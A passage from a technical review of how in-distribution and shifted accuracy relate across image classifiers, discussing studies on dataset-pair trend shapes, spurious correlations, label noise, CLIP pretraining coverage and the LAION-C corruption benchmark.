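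On Hydrophobic Core, the network selected by validation had a squared error of 22.9, while the best in the pool had 20.6, about 10% lower. The best networks typically had four times the width and twice the learning rate of those selected by validation, so the shift changed which kind of network works well. The trend here looks more like scatter than a flat line. The held-out region also differs in fitness, since every test variant is fitter than every training variant. A test sequence may closely resemble a training sequence and still have a higher fitness value than any in the training data.

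More tuning on familiar data did not help on Hydrophobic Core. After 48 trials, a search that used validation error to choose its next settings reached a median test error of 23.3, compared with 22.8 for a random search. On the lipophilicity task with new cores, the guided search did slightly better than the random one, at 0.503 compared with 0.518.

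## Cases where shift size and trend shape do not match

The second premise is that interpolation keeps the accuracy trend steep and tight, and the third is that extrapolation flattens it. Both have counterexamples among natural shifts, such as when a hospital changes its staining method or a wildlife camera moves to another valley. These shifts are a harder test than holding out a region of the data, because researchers do not choose what the models will not see.

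### Four shapes in 172 pairs of datasets

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, trained more than 31,000 networks to see how widely the linear trend holds. They started with nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned each network on one dataset, and tested it on other datasets with the same classes. Their 36 datasets cover ten tasks and give 172 pairs of ID and shifted data.

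The scatter plots for these pairs have four typical shapes. Some show a rising trend, though not always a straight one. Others form a vertical line, because the models have almost the same ID accuracy, usually close to 100%, but very different shifted accuracies. Some form a horizontal line near zero, because every model does badly after the shift. The rest are clouds without a clear trend.

The shape depends mostly on the task:

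| Task | What differs between datasets | Pairs | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | Photos, paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics, quick drawings | 30 | Rising in all pairs |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product photos, everyday photos | 12 | Rising in all pairs |
| PACS | Photos, art, cartoons, sketches | 12 | Rising or vertical |
| VLCS | Four photo collections | 12 | Rising or vertical |
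| Terra Incognita | Location of a wildlife camera | 12 | Horizontal or cloud |
| SVIRO | Simulated interiors of ten car models | 90 | Almost always vertical |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital that supplied the tissue slides | 1 | Vertical |
| FMoW, iWildCam, RxRx1 | Later years, new cameras, new laboratory batches | 3 | Rising |

Wenzel and colleagues conclude that a rising line is not the typical case, but this conclusion depends on how one counts the pairs, because SVIRO alone supplies more than half of them.

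DomainNet is the clearest problem for the third premise. Wenzel and colleagues describe it as presumably a strong covariate shift, and a network trained on photographs has probably seen little that resembles a quick line drawing. Yet all 30 of its pairs show a clear relation. Horizontal lines appear only in some Terra Incognita pairs.

Wenzel and colleagues also checked whether the relation weakens as tasks get harder. They measured difficulty as the share of ID accuracy that models lose after the shift, and found that rank correlations between ID error and shifted error were largely independent of difficulty. Rank correlations don't give slopes, and they do not publish slopes, but they do publish the average errors of all nine architectures on each task, which is enough for a rough probit fit. This table covers the six tasks that contain many pairs, plus FMoW as an example of a mild shift.

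| Task | Average ID accuracy | Average shifted accuracy | Share of accuracy lost | Probit slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 48% | 42% | 14% | 1.0 |
| SVIRO | 97% | 76% | 22% | 0.4 |
| VLCS | 86% | 64% | 26% | 0.9 |
| OfficeHome | 82% | 59% | 28% | 1.2 |
| PACS | 94% | 56% | 41% | 0.6 |
| DomainNet | 62% | 25% | 60% | 0.8 |
| Terra Incognita | 83% | 30% | 64% | 0.8 |

The slopes do not fall steadily as the accuracy loss grows. SVIRO has the flattest trend, though its models lose only about a fifth of their accuracy, and the two hardest tasks both have a slope of about 0.8. Each fit has nine points, so the slopes are imprecise, and the R² for PACS is only about 0.4.

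The averages also hide what happens within a task. Terra Incognita has a slope of 0.8 here, although its separate pairs show flat lines or clouds. Averaging over 12 pairs cancels much of the scatter and shows that better architectures still do somewhat better on new cameras overall, which no single plot could show. Something similar may explain the vertical lines. Wenzel and colleagues reject the idea that the ID tests are just too easy to separate good networks from bad ones, because the order of the models after the shift seemed largely random from pair to pair. But in the published averages, Deit or Swin (two kinds of vision transformer) has the lowest shifted error in nine of the ten tasks, which would be very unlikely if the order were random.

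DomainNet and Terra Incognita lose nearly the same share of accuracy, but their plots look entirely different. The number of classes may be part of the reason. DomainNet has 345 classes, so 25% accuracy is far above chance, while Terra Incognita has about ten, so a model at 30% is much closer to chance. Ye and colleagues' estimates of diversity shift do not distinguish the trend shapes either, since they are similarly high for Terra Incognita and PACS, though on different splits of the data.

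One comparison does favour the hypothesis. iWildCam and Terra Incognita both test how well models recognise animals at unfamiliar camera locations. The iWildCam models train on images from many cameras around the world, lose about two points of accuracy and show a rising trend. In the Terra Incognita tests, each network trains on a single location and loses about 53 points. Predicting at a new location is plausibly interpolation for a model trained on many cameras and extrapolation for a model trained on one. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

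### Familiar subgroups in new proportions

Shifts that add nothing new challenge the second premise more directly. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) built datasets from two subgroups, with the majority supplying, for example, 90% of the training pictures and the minority 10%. The ID test set has the same proportions, and the shifted test set is split evenly. If nothing changes within the subgroups, no picture is more than five times as common in the shifted set as in training, so by the density ratio this is a mild case of interpolation.

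They trained 500 models on each of six datasets, using every combination of five architectures, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths. They plotted each model's accuracy on the minority against its accuracy on the majority. The points fall on a narrow curve, which they call a moon shape. Over part of the range, models that do better on the majority do worse on the minority, and over the rest both accuracies rise together.

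The proportions of the test sets turn this curve into an accuracy trend. With the 90/10 and 50/50 mixes,

ID accuracy = 0.9 · majority accuracy + 0.1 · minority accuracy

shifted accuracy = 0.5 · majority accuracy + 0.5 · minority accuracy

If minority accuracy changes by k points for each point of majority accuracy, the raw slope is (0.5 + 0.5k) / (0.9 + 0.1k). The slope is 0 when k = −1, about 0.56 when k = 0, 1 when k = 1, and about 1.7 when k = 3. One dataset can therefore produce both a flat stretch and a steep stretch, even when every input lies within the training support.

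Mixing two groups does not automatically produce the curve. Liang and colleagues point out that if a biased coin flip decides which of two models answers, the combination falls on the straight line between them. The trained models stay well away from that line. They follow the curve whether researchers pretrain the networks or start from scratch, and also when they use training methods designed for distribution shift. A version of PACS with equal numbers of cartoons, photos and sketches also gave a curved surface in three dimensions, so unequal group sizes aren't necessary.

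Spurious correlations matter more. A spurious correlation is a link between the label and an irrelevant property that holds in the training data by accident. In one of the datasets, 88% of the cats are indoors and 88% of the dogs are outdoors. To test the effect, Liang and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 pictures of planes, birds, cars and horses to tell whether the subject moves by air or by land. Every version of the training set had 5,000 pictures per class, with 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals in total, and only the division of vehicles and animals between the two classes changed. A version with no correlation would have 3,000 planes, 3,000 cars, 2,000 birds and 2,000 horses. A strongly correlated version might have 4,500 planes, 1,500 cars, 500 birds and 3,500 horses. The stronger the correlation, the more the curve bent.

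For the three datasets without a spurious correlation, the trend was curved on raw axes but straight on the probit scale, so the bend came from the choice of scale. For the three with a spurious correlation, the trend was curved on both scales.

Liang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the gap between the two subgroups in a two-class task:

accuracy gap = [P(Y=1) · P(Y=0)] / [P(Z=1) · P(Z=0)] · |π₁ − π₀| · |TPR − TNR|

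Y is the class and Z is the subgroup. π₁ and π₀ are the shares of each class that belong to the majority subgroup, and TPR and TNR are the model's accuracies on the two classes. Suppose half the pictures show cats and half show dogs, and 90% of the cats and 10% of the dogs are indoors. A model that is right on 95% of cats and 65% of dogs has an accuracy of 92% indoors and 68% outdoors, a gap of 24 points. If its scores follow normal distributions, moving its cutoff could make it right on 84.5% of each class, and its accuracy would then be 84.5% both indoors and outdoors. Moving the cutoff back to where it was would raise indoor accuracy by 7.5 points and lower outdoor accuracy by 16.5, so the trend has a negative slope.

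This explains a tilt towards one class but not the use of a shortcut. The theorem assumes that, within a class, the image contains no information about the subgroup, so a model can't respond to the background. To cover shortcuts, Liang and colleagues ran a simulation in which they gave logistic regression genuine features with a noise level of 10 and spurious features with a noise level of 1. The moon shape appeared, and it became more curved when they added spurious features or enlarged the majority group. All the models trained to convergence in the simulation reached near-perfect accuracy on both groups, which did not happen on the real datasets.

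The result also affects people who rely on the trend without labelled data. Under spurious correlation the models share mistakes, so they agree more often than expected from their accuracy, and the accuracy estimates that *Agreement-on-the-Line* derives from agreement are too high.

### Tissue slides from a new hospital

To a person, the images in Camelyon17 change less than those in DomainNet. They are patches of lymph node tissue, and the task is to say whether a patch contains breast cancer that has spread. According to Miller and colleagues, the shift comes largely from differences in staining and imaging between hospitals. Yet models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from chance to 95% under this shift.

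Random variation between training runs does not explain this spread, which remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten independent runs. ImageNet pretraining did not strengthen the correlation either. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training pictures to add variety, significantly reduced the spread but did not remove it. This suggests that part of the problem is that the training data cover too little variation, because augmentation widens their coverage while the test slides stay the same. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest this, since the trend became tight once they adapted the networks to the new hospital's images.

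Another possible cause is that patches from the same slide or hospital resemble each other, so the test set contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. By a standard formula from survey statistics, if n patches come in groups of m, and the correlation between a model's errors within a group is r, they are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent patches. In a hypothetical test set of 80,000 patches from ten slides, with a correlation of 0.1, that is about 100. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error would then be about 4 points, compared with 0.14 for 80,000 independent patches. Even a standard error of 4 points would leave most of a 45-point range unexplained.

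Camelyon17 is hard to reconcile with either premise. If the new hospital's images count as interpolation, the trend should have been tight. If they count as extrapolation, the line should have flattened according to the third premise, but the models scattered off it instead. The Terra Incognita pairs that show clouds of points raise the same problem.

### Trends that slope downwards

Accuracy trends can slope downward as well as flatten. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, describe how models with higher ID accuracy can have lower shifted accuracy when the training labels contain errors, the models memorise those errors, and the inputs have many irrelevant features that the shift disturbs.

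The mechanism is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and gives a positive answer if the total is above zero. A feature that determines the true class can't help the classifier reproduce a wrong label, so to fit wrong labels, the classifier must put weight on irrelevant features that happen to match them. More training data improves its use of the relevant feature, which raises ID accuracy. But more data also contains more wrong labels, so the classifier uses more irrelevant features, and a shift in those features can change its answers.

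Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound for this. Suppose the classifier uses k irrelevant features, with weights between τ and M in size. The shift moves these features against the weights by γ on a weighted average, with random variation σ, and C is the largest total that any positive input receives. If k is large enough that τγk exceeds C, the shift overturns a correct positive answer with a probability of at least

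1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

For example, with weights of 0.1 and a shift of 0.25 per feature, the size they used in a simulation, each feature lowers the total by 0.025. If the largest total is 1, 40 features cancel it completely. With 50 features and that simulation's small random variation, the bound is practically 100%.

In the simulation, the irrelevant features had a standard deviation of about 0.32, so each one moved by only 0.8 standard deviations. A check of each feature's range would classify this as interpolation. But if 50 features all move in the harmful direction, the inputs are between 5 and 6 standard deviations from the centre along that direction, where there are essentially no training data.

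The simulated shift is also artificial, because Sanyal and colleagues built it from each trained model's own weights to lower that model's accuracy. When they turned the shift away from the worst direction, the trend stayed negative up to about 45 degrees and became more positive towards 90. In many dimensions, a random direction is close to 90 degrees from any given set of weights. A single natural shift would therefore produce the negative trend only if it opposed the weights of many models at once, which is possible if they all learned from the same noisy data.

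Sanyal and colleagues' experiments with satellite images avoid this objection because the models were all tested on the same shifted data, the ordinary FMoW test set of later pictures. They fine-tuned about 400 networks on FMoW pictures from five classes, choosing the pictures so that 90% followed a fixed pairing of class and world region. They also corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5.

| Training labels | Region predicts class | Networks memorise the training set | Relation between ID and shifted accuracy |
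|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Yes | Yes | Negative |
| Clean | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | Yes | No | Positive, but weaker |
| Noisy | No | Not specified | Almost none |

The first two rows are evidence against any rule based on shift size. Both use the same pictures, regions and shifted test set, so the distances between training and test images are also the same, yet the trend changes sign. A three-layer network on coloured handwritten digits gave a similar result, with a positive correlation at low label noise and a negative one at high noise.

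A noise probability of 0.5 is far higher than one would hope to find in a real dataset, and negative trends seem to be rare outside such constructions. Wenzel and colleagues found none in their 172 pairs, and they suggest that a trade-off between ID and shifted accuracy may be uncommon unless someone chooses the test set adversarially. Salaudeen and colleagues found their negatively correlated wildlife subset through a deliberate search.

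### The reply that these are not covariate shifts

A defender of the hypothesis can say that it concerns covariate shift, and that these cases involve more than a change of inputs. This has some force for Camelyon17, which Wenzel and colleagues describe as presumably a partial label shift, meaning that tumours may be more or less common at the new hospital. But a change in class frequencies can't produce the observed spread in accuracy. If the two classes are equally common in the ID test, a model with 95% ID accuracy is right on at least 90% of each class. It would therefore stay at 90% or above on any other mix of the same kinds of patches, but some models fell to 50%, so the patches themselves must have changed.

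The reply also does not cover the moon shape. A cat on a lawn is still a cat, so the correct label for every picture stays the same when outdoor cats become more common. This is covariate shift if the input is the whole picture. It looks like a change in the labelling rule only if we describe each picture by its background.

Label noise makes the training labels follow a different rule from the test labels, so the shift from training to test data is more than a covariate shift. But an accuracy trend compares two test sets, and in the simulation by Sanyal and colleagues both have clean labels and differ only in their inputs. The noise affects what the models learn, which the hypothesis doesn't restrict.

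A better defence would replace the strict boundary of the support with a graded measure of coverage. In the experiment with planes and birds, a stronger correlation means fewer examples of the rare pairings, so the curve bends more as coverage gets thinner. This result is consistent with the idea behind the hypothesis. Using a graded measure would limit the second premise to well-covered inputs, but it would not help with the satellite images, where clean and noisy labels cover the same inputs.

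If the defender does exclude shifts in the labelling rule, some apparent successes must be excluded too. *Data Curation Matters* studies tabular data, where such shifts are common, and its task is to predict whether people in different US states earn more than $50,000. Researchers converted each row of the table into text and then used a language model to turn the text into a vector. Many classifiers trained on these vectors gave every person the same answer. The accuracy of such a classifier in each state is the share of people there for whom that answer is correct. If 60% of people in one state and 80% in another earn less than the threshold, every classifier that always predicts the lower income lands on the point (60, 80). A cluster of classifiers at that point and a cluster of working classifiers elsewhere can give a high R², even if neither cluster has a trend of its own.

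## How broad pretraining changes which shifts are extrapolation

Whether a test set counts as extrapolation depends on the training data as much as on the test set. A pencil sketch falls outside a training set of photographs, but probably inside one with hundreds of millions of web images. If the support of the training data determines the slope, broader training data should improve the accuracy trend on the same sketches.

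The mixture formula gives a sense of the expected effect of pretraining (a first round of training on another, usually larger dataset). In the earlier example, half of the shifted inputs lay outside the training support, and models with 80% and 90% ID accuracy scored 45% and 50% after the shift. If pretraining covers half of those outside inputs, the same models score 62.5% and 70%. The line is higher, and its raw slope rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

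In the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues, pretrained classifiers can lie above the line because pretraining data may contain information about the direction in which the shift moves the signal. The model predicts only a higher line, with the same probit slope.

### Measuring the gain over the old line

Researchers usually express the gain from pretraining as effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced to measure how far a model lies above the trend line of standard models. A model can have positive effective robustness and still be less accurate under shift than a standard model. Networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of neighbouring video frames. Yet the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than an ordinary ResNet-50, because this training had also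 lowered their ID accuracy. Effective robustness also doesn't measure slope, so to find out whether pretraining steepens a trend, one has to fit a separate line to a family of pretrained models.

More data did not reliably raise effective robustness. On newly collected test sets such as ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images lost 0.23. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that changing the size of the training set without changing its distribution does not affect effective robustness. The coverage explanation predicts this, since more images of the same kind cover few new regions.

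### Which ID accuracy to compare against

CLIP is the main example of a broadly trained model. It learns to match pictures with their captions, and it can classify a picture zero-shot, meaning without further training, by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP models trained on web data had very high effective robustness when researchers used ImageNet accuracy as the ID accuracy, but ImageNet is not their training distribution. As the earlier comparison with YFCC showed, changing the ID test set can reverse which models look more robust.

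Shi and colleagues therefore use one ID test set for each training distribution. LAION, a web collection of captioned pictures, has no class labels, so they matched its captions with ImageNet class names and held out a balanced test set. They also trained models on mixtures of ImageNet and LAION, then replaced the baseline line with a plane:

logit(shifted accuracy) = w₁ · logit(ImageNet accuracy) + w₂ · logit(LAION accuracy) + b

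The table shows how well the line and the plane fit 107 models and gives the average effective robustness of the 14 models trained only on LAION. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings, sculptures and cartoons.

| Shifted test set | R², line | R², plane | Effective robustness, line | Effective robustness, plane |
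|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 8.7 | −1.1 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers. This is a fair conclusion about robustness as a property of the training method, but it does not contradict the coverage explanation. The LAION test set presumably contains drawings, because LAION does, so LAION accuracy partly measures how well a model recognises drawings. Controlling for LAION accuracy would then remove the advantage that broader coverage provides. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that test sets such as ImageNet-Sketch may no longer be out-of-distribution for models trained on web data.

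### When pretraining moves the line

Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on three other datasets and compared them with networks trained from scratch. Pretraining raised accuracy both in and out of distribution on all three. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, the pretrained networks were further up the same line as the networks trained from scratch. On iWildCam, the wildlife-camera data, they followed a different line with a tighter fit (R² of 0.88, compared with 0.54 for networks trained from scratch). That line depended partly on the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, during fine-tuning.

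They conjecture, but did not test, that ImageNet shows objects from more viewpoints than the iWildCam training data, so networks pretrained on it learn to ignore viewpoint, which helps at a new camera. Satellite images are all taken looking straight down, so ignoring viewpoint helps little there. This explanation fits the hypothesis quite well, because it implies that pretraining changes the line only where it adds variation missing from the ID data.

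ImageNet networks applied directly to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, without fine-tuning, formed another line, closer to the diagonal. The earlier line therefore lies below the diagonal partly because training on CIFAR-10 favours the CIFAR-10 test set. The new line was still below the diagonal, so the rebuilt test set also seems to be harder.

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* gives a theoretical reason for the different outcomes. Take logistic regression in which all training inputs lie in a subspace, meaning that they never vary in some directions. Each training step adds a weighted sum of training inputs to the weights, so training never changes the weights in the missing directions. If training reaches the lowest possible loss, the result is

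final weights = part fixed by the training data + part of the initial weights perpendicular to the training data

For example, suppose a classifier scores pictures with a weighted sum of two features, animal shape and headlight glare, and all the training pictures are daytime pictures with zero glare. Training sets the weight on shape to, say, 1 and doesn't change the weight on glare. If that weight started at a random value of −0.5, a night picture with a shape value of 1 and a glare of 3 scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is the wrong class. A pretrained classifier that starts with a glare weight of 0 scores 1 and gets it right. The two classifiers give identical answers on every daytime picture, so in this model pretraining can help only outside the training support.

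The researchers checked this with four altered versions of ImageNet. The two in-support shifts were a colour tint that predicted the label in training but not in the test, and a change in class frequencies. The two out-of-support shifts were random tints that appeared only in the test, and upside-down pictures. Pretrained models had close to zero effective robustness on the in-support shifts and substantial effective robustness on the out-of-support ones. Making the in-support biases stronger or weaker did not change this.

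Real test sets showed a similar contrast. The researchers fitted a baseline to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and compared it with 55 models pretrained on other data. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs. Some pretrained models beat the baseline substantially on ImageNet-Sketch, but none beat it by more than 1.80 points on ImageNet-V2. The researchers also used a classifier to split natural test sets into pictures that could have come from ImageNet and those that could not, and report that the same principle seems to hold.

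This is the best evidence that support matters, although it concerns the height of the trend line, not its slope. The models trained from scratch followed a strong linear trend on all four synthetic shifts, even the two out-of-support ones. However, the baseline was a single network at successive stages of training, which is a narrow family of models.

Pretraining also does not fix a misleading correlation in the fine-tuning data, because those data already determine the model's answers. In a hair-colour task, fine-tuning on 64 pictures chosen to remove such a correlation gave a more robust model than fine-tuning on the whole biased dataset.

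### Removing similar pictures, then whole styles

Researchers can test whether coverage explains CLIP's accuracy on sketches by removing the relevant pictures from the training data and retraining. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed pictures that resembled those in the test sets. They measured resemblance by the cosine similarity between feature vectors from a CLIP network. This similarity predicted accuracy well. CLIP was right on about 35% of the sketches whose nearest training picture had a similarity of 0.38, and on up to 69% of those with near-duplicates in the training data.

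They started from 200 million LAION images, with near-duplicates already removed, and added ImageNet's training images. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar than that, so that LAION was no closer to the test set than ImageNet was. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images.

| Pictures removed | Number removed | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet |
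|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2% | 72.9% | 68.7% |
| Too similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% | 68.3% |
| Too similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9% | 69.5% | 68.7% |
| Too similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.1% |

The trend for models trained on ImageNet predicts about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch at this level of ImageNet accuracy. The retrained CLIP still scored 30 points higher, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close similarity between training and test images does not explain most of its performance. But they noted that deleting pictures similar to a dog sketch leaves other sketches, such as cat sketches, in the training set.

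Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that this objection mattered. At least 11 million renditions had survived the earlier deletions. This time they removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether the picture kept fine texture, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest. With strict cutoffs, this gave 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions. They also removed pictures of the wrong style from the test sets. Here are the average accuracies of CLIP networks trained on 57 million pictures each:

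| Training data | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural pictures, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing under a quarter of the pictures with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions but barely changed accuracy on photographs. CLIP's lead on drawings therefore depends largely on having seen drawings in training. The 17.8% figure is probably a little too high as a measure of pure extrapolation, because the natural set may still contain some renditions misclassified as natural.

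The experiment also gives a rough idea of the slope. The researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures. At every size, the natural-only networks did about as well on photographs as networks trained on random LAION pictures, but had only about 0.4 times their accuracy on most rendition test sets. If accuracy on renditions rose from 10% to 40% for the random-LAION networks as the training set grew, it would rise from 4% to 16% for the natural-only networks. Their slope would be 0.4 times as large in raw accuracy and about 0.74 times as large on the probit scale. Leaving out the style would thus flatten the trend somewhat, but much of the flattening in raw accuracy comes from the line being lower.

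Networks trained on a larger number of natural pictures also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, which suggests that the two kinds of picture share useful features. A training set can apparently cover a style with relatively few examples of it, even if most of its pictures are in another style.

### Corruptions that are rare on the web

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution for web-trained models, because blur, noise and compression damage are also common in web pictures. They built a replacement from six artificial distortions at five levels each. Mosaic replaces the tiles of a picture with small pictures of matching colour. Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short coloured strokes, and Glitched shifts strips and colour channels sideways. The other three brighten and darken squares in a checkerboard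 pattern, cover the picture with geometric shapes, or cover it with stickers. Models and people sort the distorted pictures into 16 broad classes.

The Fréchet distance from LAION, measured in CLIP features, is about 70 for the new set and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The new set is therefore farther away, but ImageNet-C may still lie outside LAION's support. Li and colleagues also treat low accuracy as a sign that a test set is more out-of-distribution, which is circular for a study of slopes.

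Their fine-tuning experiment helps separate missing coverage from lost signal. They took a large network pretrained on LAION and fine-tuned it on other pictures with the same distortions. Its accuracy on undistorted pictures was 99.8% before fine-tuning. The table shows its accuracy at the strongest level of four distortions:

| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 14.7% | 47.7% |
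| Vertical Lines | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Glitched | 47.1% | 93.4% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 56.6% | 92.5% |

For three of the four, fine-tuning recovered more than 80% of the lost accuracy, so missing coverage caused most of the loss. For mosaic, it recovered only about 40%, possibly because mosaic removes more of the signal. Li and colleagues caution that the fine-tuned network probably relies on cues that people would not use.

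Among 16 image classifiers with published accuracies, those that do better on ImageNet also tend to do much better on these distortions, so extrapolation does not flatten the trend here. A rough fit of average LAION-C accuracy against ImageNet accuracy gives a raw slope of about 3.7 and a probit slope of about 2.4, with an R² of 0.93 on the probit scale. A ResNet-50 with 81.2% accuracy on ImageNet scores 19.9% on LAION-C, while the best network, with 89.8% on ImageNet, scores 67.5%. The best human participant scores 55.2% on LAION-C.

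The more accurate classifiers also tend to have broader training data, which could account for part of this steepness. But the slope is about 3 among the eight models pretrained on larger collections, so the difference between ImageNet-only and pretrained models does not explain it. A bigger problem is that the horizontal axis shows accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet classes, where the models span only 77% to 90%, while LAION-C uses 16 classes. ID accuracy on the same 16 classes would probably give a different slope.
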